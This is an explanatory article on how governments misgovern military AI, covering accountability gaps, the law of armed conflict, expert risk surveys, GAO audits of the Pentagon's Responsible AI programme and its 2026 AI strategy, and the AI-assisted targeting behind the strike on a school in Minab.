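# Mis-governance of artificial intelligence as a concern in defence policy research

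## What governing AI badly means in defence research

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, defend networks, train soldiers and pick out targets. Governments decide which of these systems to buy, who may use them and who checks that they work. Defence researchers, state auditors and parliamentary committees study how governments can make these decisions badly, but they have no shared name for the subject. "Mis-governance" is only a convenient label. Debates about governing advanced AI also often lack clarity over key terms, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*.

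### Governance and mis-governance

The usual starting point is a pair of definitions from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), a talk from his time at Oxford, he first described governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. He then gave a normative sense, in which governance means a good set of such processes, usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. *AI Governance* (2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, kept both senses and added "safe" to the list.

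In the descriptive sense, AI governance is the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build, buy and use AI. A defence ministry with no written AI policy still has AI governance, because its purchasing rules, its habits and its contractors' terms of sale all affect what soldiers end up using. The normative sense adds a standard for judging that governance. DCAF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector* (2025), a briefing from a Geneva centre that advises states on the control of their security forces, offers one for defence. Under this standard, the state should provide security effectively and accountably, with democratic civilian control, the rule of law and respect for human rights.

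Mis-governance is governance that is missing, unsuited, unenforced or abused, so that avoidable harm follows or real benefits are lost. The harm must be avoidable because war kills civilians even when commanders carefully follow good rules, so a death does not by itself show that anyone governed badly. To show mis-governance, a critic has to identify something that a person with authority could reasonably have done differently, and show that it would probably have made a difference.

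Two other problems often accompany bad governance of AI. One is misuse by an enemy. In March 2022, for example, hackers put a forged video of President Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. DCAF lists such fakes among the risks to armed forces, along with poisoning of the data that military systems learn from. The other problem is malfunction. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery wrongly classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew.

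The Patriot case also shows how a malfunction can become a question of governance. Besides the software's error, the British board of inquiry examined the breadth of the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the crew's training, all of which people had chosen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts, uses a taxonomy that separates malicious use, system failure and governance failure. These categories help with counting, but they tend to overlap in an investigation, where it is more useful to ask whether someone had the power to require a check that would have caught the error or weakened the attack.

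### Four forms, and the opposite fault

In its simplest form, mis-governance means that people start using an AI system before anyone has decided what they may do with it. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) gives a civilian example. In 2023 the British Cabinet Office warned civil servants against typing sensitive official data into AI text generators. By then, staff across Whitehall were already using them to draft policy and letters. An employee can take up a new tool in minutes, while a rule takes months or years, a difference the paper calls "speed asymmetry". The paper's typology comes from a reading of the literature on civil agencies and has yet to be tested in interviews and case studies, so it is a source of hypotheses about armies more than evidence about them. Rules are also missing in defence because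 lawmakers often leave defence out of AI laws. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and DCAF found in 2025 that no universally accepted framework for defence AI existed.

A government can also write a sensible rule but lack the institutional capacity to apply it, meaning the staff, skills, money, data access and authority the rule requires. Suppose a ministry requires test and evaluation, which means checking before and during use that a system works as intended and that its limits are known. If the ministry buys sixty systems a year and employs only four people who can do this, it will sign off most of them without properly checking them. Salahuddin and colleagues describe government security units that are competent enough but sized for the workload of an earlier period. Testers may also lack access because the contractor holds the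 model and its training data, and the contract never required it to share them. This kind of mis-governance is easy to miss from outside because the published policy looks complete.

In other cases a rule exists and staff apply it, but nobody is accountable when things go wrong. Salahuddin and colleagues use the term "governance vacuum" for cases where the technology, security, legal and purchasing departments each have a defined task, but none of those tasks covers frontline staff's everyday use of AI. Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody holds it, which Saeri and colleagues, borrowing the term, call an "accountability sink". In a strike on a target that software recommended, for example, a company may have trained the model, a programme office accepted it, an intelligence unit supplied the data, an analyst approved the recommendation and a commander authorised the attack.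 Each of them can truthfully say that someone else made the decisive mistake.

The remaining form is the bad rule that a government sets on purpose or under pressure. An official may abuse their position by removing a safeguard to hide conduct or reward a supplier. Probably more often, the official believes that a rival will not wait. Dafoe argues that a high-stakes race pushes the parties to cut corners on safety and to sacrifice anything else of value that can be traded for a competitive edge. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) describes a different pressure. States depend on private companies for most military AI. The more freely a state lets those companies work, the more it gains from their expertise, but the less it can prevent them from doing poor work or putting the technology to uses it does not want. Johansen and Kruck argue that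 strong rivalry between states pulls governments towards tighter control. But when technology moves fast and the need for private expertise outweighs the wish for control, they expect governments to choose "soft regulation", meaning voluntary guidelines with weak monitoring and no enforcement.

A government can loosen a safeguard without mis-governing. If it weighs the risk openly, accepts it for a stated reason and keeps monitoring it, it has made a trade-off, which may be the right one. Loosening becomes mis-governance when officials don't assess the risk or when they hide it. This is hard to prove because the evidence of motive is usually classified, and outsiders can see only that a safeguard has gone.

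Governments can also govern AI badly by keeping useful systems from soldiers through excessive process, such as overlapping approvals, repeated paperwork and purchasing cycles longer than the useful life of the software. Soldiers go without protection while a counter-drone program waits two years for a certificate, and civilians near a target may be killed because a tool that would have warned the pilot is not yet in use. Johansen and Kruck argue that under "hard regulation", with binding rules, oversight bodies and sanctions, the state gains control but loses some of the companies' competence. They trace American policy on autonomous weapons from joint capacity-building with companies to soft rules, then to attempts to build expertise inside the state, and finally to hard rules. They attribute these changes to policymakers' dissatisfaction with what each arrangement sacrifices. RAND's *Strategic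 Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* lists effective governance and regulation among the things that determine military competitiveness, alongside talent, data and computing power.

Necessary and obstructive steps both look like delay to the person waiting, so a fair test is whether the step could have changed the decision. A trial that might lead the ministry to reject or restrict a system is worth the delay, but a fourth signature from someone who has never refused is not. The harm done by over-regulation is harder to document than the harm done by recklessness, because a strike that goes wrong leaves bodies and witnesses, while no record shows which soldiers a delayed system would have saved. Companies that complain of red tape also have a financial interest in faster approval. Claims of over-regulation therefore deserve a hearing, but they need as much proof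 as claims of recklessness.

### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no person or body can in practice be made to answer for it. The idea entered the debate from philosophy. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the ordinary view that we may hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. He argued that when a machine keeps learning while in use, its manufacturer cannot foresee its behaviour and its operator cannot correct it in time. If the machine does harm, nobody meets the condition for blame. Society must then either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

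Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame if such a weapon committed what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the system could err, and the more autonomous it is, the less their design determines what it does. The officer who sent it did not order the crime and could not have predicted it. The machine itself cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not fit to bear full responsibility themselves.

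The argument depends on the claim that the officer cannot fairly be blamed, and most objections are to this claim. An officer who launches a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, in a place with civilians, does wrong by launching it. The officer could not have foreseen a particular death because the weapon was unpredictable, but that unpredictability is also what made the launch reckless. We judge people who fire into a crowd without choosing a victim in the same way.

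The law provides a second reply. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in war. Commanders must supervise those under them and prevent and punish their crimes. Neither treaty makes an exception for software. In principle, then, someone is nearly always legally responsible, but often the evidence or the will to act is missing. Investigators may have no log of what the system displayed and what the analyst did with it. Officials may classify the record, prosecutors may decline to open a case, and the families of the dead usually have no court in which they can sue a foreign state.

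This reply rebuts the claim that responsibility vanishes, but it leaves a difficulty in criminal law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander is liable for failing to control subordinates only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. Five people who were each a little careless may therefore cause a massacre without any of them being a criminal. The state is still accountable and owes reparation, even when no individual can be convicted.

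Most military AI in use is less exotic than the machines that Matthias and Sparrow imagined. A decision-support system gathers and ranks information or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. That person's approval may not close the responsibility gap. It may involve little judgement if the person has seconds to decide, cannot see why the software ranked one building above another, and is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The most junior person in the chain then risks being blamed for a decision already largely determined by the design of the system and the pace of the operation. Human control requires that people make, or can effectively change, decisions to use force, so formal approval alone may not be enough.

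### The legal minimum

The law of armed conflict sets a minimum standard for judging military AI, because it applies to an attack whether or not software was involved. Three of its rules govern targeting.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, whatever the outcome. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful, and to give warning where circumstances permit.

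Software affects how people carry out each of these duties, but it does not take over any of them. A program that ranks buildings by their likely military use can help an officer tell a barracks from a clinic, but it can also repeat an error from an old database and make it look precise. It cannot calculate whether an attack is proportionate, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. What counts as "feasible" may change as tools improve. If a commander has software that could check for recent civilian activity in a minute, failing to run it becomes harder to defend.

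The fourth element, the weapons review, is the one legal check that comes before anyone is hurt. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel, whose forces use AI heavily, have not joined the protocol. The three targeting rules still bind them as customary law, and the United States reviews weapons under its own policy, but the treaty does not oblige either to conduct the review. The wording of Article 36 also fits a missile better than a program that only recommends targets, which a state can argue is not a weapon at all. If developers update a model every few weeks, the version in use may differ from the one the lawyers approved.

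### What experts think of the risk

No one has measured mis-governance directly. The two studies that come closest to showing how seriously specialists take it differ a good deal in method and purpose.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and can revise its answers after seeing other members' anonymous answers and reasons. Their panel had 272 AI experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

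One of the 24 risks was "governance failure", defined as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI development and so leave its risks unmanaged. This definition covers missing rules well and a government's lack of capacity fairly well, but it hardly covers rules that someone bends on purpose. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from governance failure at about 14 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are. (Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14 to 17 per cent covering both this risk and "competitive dynamics", and 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics alone.) In a second scenario, with pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. That drop is hard to interpret, because a scenario in which governments make sensible efforts already includes less governance failure.

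One anonymous panellist gave a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe from governance failure, reasoning that states might secretly develop large numbers of autonomous weapons, which could threaten people far beyond the area their makers intended. Another objected to the idea that governments are vulnerable to governance failure, arguing that governments are responsible for it.

The panel also rated 14 sectors of the economy and placed national security among the three most vulnerable, with information and finance. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' MIT website, defines the national security sector as the establishments of the armed forces. The experts agreed most strongly about the sector's exposure to AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These ratings concern how badly armed forces could be hurt, and the panel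 did not rate how well ministries govern their own systems.

These numbers should be treated with caution because the panellists are specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do. Some had volunteered through a public form, and only 12 listed a government employer. The panel also put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 per cent or more, so governance failure does not stand out. The study does support the more modest finding that 155 of the 272 panellists claimed expertise in governance failure, more than in any other risk except the opacity of AI systems, and that they still regarded it as a serious danger after seeing one another's reasons.

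The other study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), addressed defence directly. In March 2024 the British defence and foreign ministries commissioned RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute RAND, to map the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. The researchers had one month. According to RAND, they reviewed about 200 sources from a longlist of 1,500, interviewed more than 50 officials and experts from government, NATO, the UN, industry, universities and campaign groups, and drew on seven workshops and two parliamentary inquiries.

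The priority list from Black and colleagues' British-commissioned study includes the erosion of the rules-based international order and of governance institutions, alongside deepfakes, the arming of non-state groups and the effects of AI on nuclear deterrence. Saeri's Delphi panel worried that weak governance would let AI do harm, whereas Black's team worried that military AI would weaken the institutions that govern states. Each problem can worsen the other, since a weakened institution is less able to write new rules. Black and colleagues acknowledged that AI's effects are deeply uncertain and that their ranking is a first attempt. It draws on a month of reading and interviews, which can show what informed people worry about but not how often those worries come true. They also held that an issue may become a risk or an opportunity depending on how quickly and effectively states adapt, so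 too much process could be a problem as well as too little.

### Four questions for each case

Evidence that governments are failing has to come from particular decisions. Four questions allow comparison between cases as different as a set of principles such as the Pentagon's, a single event such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and a negotiation such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

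Judging whether a military AI system was badly governed involves four questions. The first is who had authority. A policy may name one person when another, sometimes a company employee, could in fact have stopped the purchase, changed the software or refused the strike. The second is what rule applied, whether a treaty, a ministry's directive, a contract or a company's conditions of use, and whether it was binding and in force at the time. The third is who had the means to check, which depends on people, time, access to data and the power to say no. The fourth is what happened after a failure. An inquiry may have published its findings or kept them secret. Someone may have lost a post, paid compensation or changed the procedure, or the system may have gone back into use unchanged.

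## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, adopted ethical principles for AI earlier than most defence ministries. It calls its approach to safe, lawful and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The department wrote down its intentions and assigned most of the work to named offices, so an auditor can compare what officials promised with what they did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published such a comparison on 14 October 2026.

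### From principles to tasks

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for AI. The principles require people to exercise judgement and care over AI and remain responsible for it. Developers must try to reduce unintended bias, a principle the department called "equitable" AI. Staff must be able to trace how a system works, and testers must check that it is reliable for its defined uses. Operators must be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

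The principles are too general for a programme manager to act on. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them in a memorandum and added six areas of work, called "tenets". These cover oversight bodies; soldiers' trust in the AI they use, built through training, testing and real-time monitoring; buying and maintaining systems; setting formal requirements for them; cooperation with industry and allies; and a skilled workforce. A Responsible AI Working Council, with members from across the department, was to turn the tenets into a plan. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Deputy Secretary also asked the council to identify the skills the department needed and advise on how to include Responsible AI in purchasing.

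The Department of Defense published the plan in 2022 as the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, usually called the Pathway. It has 64 "lines of effort", each tied to a tenet and assigned to an office. Member organisations had to name or hire a Responsible AI lead, who would report progress and obstacles to the council and, when necessary, to the Deputy Secretary. The council had to formalise its role in a charter.

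Also in 2022, the department set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the chief AI office) and put it in charge of Responsible AI. According to GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, the chief AI office writes guidance and provides tools and training, while the "components" (the military services, defence agencies and similar bodies) carry out their own lines of effort and find their own money and people. This division makes sense because a navy hunting submarines and an agency making maps need different things from AI, and a small central office could not run hundreds of projects. However, a component short of specialists can let its tasks slide, and the council was where central officials would find out.

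The status of the documents adds to the difficulty. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo and not in a department instruction. They are something the department "has signaled that should be implemented", she said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An instruction is a numbered document that the affected offices review before a senior official signs it. It sets out who must do what, inspectors can hold a programme to its text, and it stays in force until someone formally changes or cancels it. A memorandum from the Deputy Secretary still carries authority, and a subordinate who openly ignored it would be taking a risk. But it can state aims without procedures, and the next leadership can replace it with another memorandum. For autonomous weapons, the department issued a formal directive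 that requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use, but most military AI falls outside it.

### What the auditors found in 2026

GAO began its audit in September 2024 because a Senate committee asked it to review how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI "use cases", meaning specific situations in which it uses AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the true total was probably higher. One of the best-known use cases is Maven, a project begun in 2017 that detects and labels objects in images and video.

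Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pathway remained unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after the department published the document. The count gives small and large tasks equal weight, so the programme may be further along or further behind than the 35 completed efforts suggest.

A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, for the chief AI office's Responsible AI Division, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit. In February 2026 only three people held posts there, and officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring. The Pathway never expected the division to examine all 378 uses of AI, which three people could not have done, but components were asking for help that only a central team could readily give. KJZZ reported that officials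 wanted more access to people who knew the guidelines.

The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI and a contribution to government-wide material on AI risk. During the gap, four components had problems that they thought joint discussion would have eased. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what other components had already tried. The council still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it meets, although the Pathway called for one in 2022, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

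GAO also surveyed ten components about one use of AI each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their examples included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps with little prompting.

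On oversight the answers were fairly good. All ten had taken at least one step towards applying the governance tenet to the chosen system. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. EconoTimes gives the full count for three further questions:

- **Risks.** Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not.
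- **Requirements.** Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- **Monitoring.** Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Three did not know.

Careful teams find risks, although news reports presented the six identified risks as a warning sign. The four respondents who found none may have had harmless systems or may not have looked, and the survey does not show which. The answer about requirements is more worrying, because requirements set what a contractor must deliver and what testers check. If they do not include an analyst's ability to trace an output to its source, for example, the contractor need not provide it, and the system can pass every test without it.

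Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty about monitoring. But monitoring is hard to add later if the contract did not secure access to the model. The Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. The Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks.

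GAO examined ten cases out of at least 378 and says that its findings do not generalise. The answers are also officials' accounts of their own programmes, and officials have reasons to report progress. GAO collected them between 12 June and 14 August 2025, before the department's leaders ordered it, in January 2026, to speed up. The findings on posts, meetings and unfinished tasks are more reliable, because they come from the department's records and from officials admitting to shortfalls in their own office.

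### Eleven open recommendations

In October 2026, GAO recommended that the chief AI office issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. Eight days later it had carried out neither, but so short a delay shows little about whether it will. Its response to GAO's earlier audits is a better guide.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that nine Defense Department AI strategies and plans lacked full accounts of resources and risks, and that the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. Of GAO's seven recommendations, the department has completed the six that asked for better strategies, roadmaps, performance measures and common definitions. The remaining one asks it to define who is responsible for what when its organisations work together on AI. Officials promised a charter for the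 chief AI office by October 2024, followed by a directive on roles. They issued the charter in November 2024, but had not issued the directive when the department reorganised the office in August 2025 and had to revise the charter as well. They now expect to finish in April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, made the same complaint at a hearing in May 2025, saying that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

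Purchasing has gone more slowly. In June 2023 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no department-wide guidance on buying AI. GAO recommended that the department write some and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then adapt it. The department has partly addressed the first recommendation, with a strategy and a draft decision aid. The services have mostly waited for the department, and the three recommendations to them are still open.

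GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the department also could not fully identify the people who do AI work or the posts that need AI skills, which makes it hard to forecast how many people to hire. The department has partly met one of the study's three recommendations, and the other two remain open. Officials planned to label the relevant jobs in personnel systems by September 2026 and said they needed more money to finish. They had given GAO no further update by September 2025.

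GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined whether agencies learn from the AI they buy. It covered 13 purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Defense Department. Defence officials said they were not ready to share lessons, such as useful contract terms on testing or data rights, because department policy did not require anyone to collect them. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to change the policy, and the recommendation remains open.

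In these five reports, GAO has given the department and its services 17 recommendations on managing AI. Eleven remain open, two of them partly met. Because GAO cannot compel an agency to act, it asked Congress in October 2026 to consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on roles and the workforce.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum that committed the Pentagon to becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum launched seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarm testing, AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single leader who reports every month.

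The memorandum has the same formal rank as the one that created the tenets, but Hegseth did more to enforce it. He set deadlines of 30, 60, 90 and 180 days, told the services to name responsible officials, and ordered a budget review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. The Pathway also had metrics and timelines, but no consequences have been reported for the offices that fell behind.

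Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules set by the department rather than by Congress. The obstacles he listed include limits on data sharing, security approvals, contracting rules, and test and evaluation. The board cannot waive a statute, such as the law that bars major weapon programmes from full production until they have passed realistic operational tests. But much AI software is not a major weapon programme. Neither the tenets nor the Pathway is based on a statute, so programme managers can now ask the board to waive them.

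Hegseth also ordered the chief AI office to get the newest AI models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. A newer model may be more accurate and harder to attack, so keeping an old one is not safe by default. But the deadline leaves little time for testing. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, and testers have less than a month to find out how it fails, on military data, at the particular tasks soldiers will give it. They then have to repeat the work for the next version.

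Hegseth also redefined Responsible AI. Earlier guidance used the term to mean designing, testing and monitoring systems so that people could trust them throughout their use. In a January speech in Texas, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he defined it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He declared the days of "equitable AI" over, although "equitable" is one of the five principles of 2020. He also wanted models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. That demand was central to the department's later dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

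The new definition keeps legality and security, and reasonably asks for truthfulness. It does not mention tracing outputs, monitoring systems in use or being able to switch them off. Hegseth did not formally cancel the older principles, and GAO still treats them as the basis of the programme. But he told the chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, so officials who must choose between the two versions know that he prefers the new one.

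### Who is left to check

Some of the most important changes came before the strategy. According to the defence policy journal War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days to do it. This office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, independently of the people who build and buy them. It has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Division began work on clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026 but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. The department also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and those cuts drew attention after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

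Outsiders can learn little about how well Maven performs. In the latest public figures, from 2024, it correctly identified objects 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts in the same Army evaluations. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but War on the Rocks reported that the department has no independent benchmark to check this and relies largely on tests that suppliers provide. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of four national security priorities for AI. He ordered work on common testing methods but did not fund it or put an office in charge of assurance.

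In August 2025 the department moved the chief AI office under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The head of the office had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, who can overrule a military service. Michael also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so he supervises both the people who write safeguards for AI and the body that can waive them. Hegseth said that Congress had given the under secretary power to direct the services, and Michael could use it to make them finish the 29 outstanding efforts. The Secretary's monthly reports, however, measure speed of deployment.

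Congress can also check on the department by requiring reports. The number it demands rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures in *Pentagon officials say AI use in the agency has increased by 1,775%*. In June 2026 Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that AI can help write these reports. He described loading the relevant papers into a model and getting a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) also mentions another official, Jacob Glassman, who in April described using AI for a report that a short-staffed team owed to Congress.

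Using a model to draft these reports may be sensible. Many required reports are routine, and late ones don't help committees. An official who checks a draft against the documents and signs it is as accountable as one who wrote every line. But part of the value of those 200 hours may come from officials phoning a programme office and learning, for example, that a test had failed. The model works only from the papers the department chooses to load, so it can't find a failure they leave out. No one has publicly identified a false statement in a report drafted this way, but Congress may not know which reports to examine. In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies were putting the adoption of AI ahead of governing it.

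### Whether slowness is the greater risk

Hegseth defended the changes by arguing that the old system was dangerous too. He told an audience at SpaceX that the department had moved inventions from laboratory to battlefield over decades, through "committees and councils that coordinated but never decided", while rivals were arming. He abolished three such councils and made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, with power to decide, so that companies and soldiers would get answers quickly. He argued that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave fully as its makers and users intend.

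His critics accept much of this description. An article in War on the Rocks calls the removal of non-statutory barriers "long overdue". Certifying that one system is secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months, while an AI model may change every few weeks. GAO also criticised the testing system in a December 2025 audit. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, testers play a largely reactive role, and the department's policies for its most expensive weapons mostly leave out the early, repeated tests that successful companies use.

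The general rule that Hegseth draws from this is harder to defend. He compares two risks without estimating either, and he applies the result to every use of AI. A clumsy summary of a personnel file wastes someone's afternoon, but an error in software that ranks targets can kill people, so checking that software may justify a month's delay. Hegseth had good reason to abolish councils that never changed a decision, but he also listed test and evaluation among the blockers, even though it can change decisions.

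Evidence that the reorganisation speeds delivery is mixed so far. The pace-setting projects had until July 2026 to hold their first demonstrations. War on the Rocks reported that the department missed the deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status, though secrecy could partly explain this. Officials have pointed to a 1,775 per cent rise in AI use in about six months, but GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, so use probably started from a low base, and the figure does not measure whether the work got better. The leadership has probably made it much quicker for office workers to get an AI assistant, but there is no public evidence yet that it has sped up the harder military projects.

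GAO holds that assurance speeds up adoption, because people use tools they trust. The idea comes from the department's own 2022 Pathway, and GAO uses it to argue that a fully staffed Responsible AI Division would help the department adopt AI faster. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". GAO's claim is plausible, but it has not measured the effect. A survey of ten systems cannot show whether the programmes that followed the tenets reached soldiers sooner than those that did not.

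The best support for the claim that testing speeds adoption comes from GAO's comparison with private companies, which found that firms that bring complex products to market quickly involve testers early and test often. Companies can withdraw a faulty product, though, and they do not operate under enemy fire. The 2026 war with Iran is evidence against the strong form of the claim. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used a commercial AI model within the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for fusing intelligence and managing targets, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Commanders under pressure evidently did not wait for the department to build an independent way of evaluating such models. Lack of trust may slow the spread of AI to cautious units in peacetime, but it did not prevent AI's use on the first day of a war, when an undetected fault could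 do the most damage.

Even if Hegseth is right that delay is the greater danger, that does not justify halving the testing office. Testing early and often takes more testers, and a smaller staff must either take longer over each system or test fewer systems. His defenders can reply that the central office duplicates the work of the Army, Navy and Air Force's own test agencies. But those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, and Congress created the independent office in 1983 because it doubted that the services would test their own weapons hard enough.

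## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. American planners had run their target lists through the Maven Smart System, so the strike soon became the best-known case in the debate over AI in targeting. The US government has not accepted responsibility.

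Most of what outsiders know about the planning comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and more than two dozen other people described targeting procedures or gave background.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and seven parents. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports both his count and that of independent investigators, who found 157 dead, 123 of them children. The higher figures date from earlier in the year. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon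 Report*, gave at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. The later, lower counts are probably better, since early tolls from a collapsed building often count some victims twice.

### How a planned target reaches a missile

Google built the first version of Maven but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and Palantir took over the work (Defense One, 2026). The name now covers both the object-detection algorithms and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The system can suggest targets, rank them, match each one with a weapon and pass the plan up the chain of command for approval. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.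 According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 article in Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

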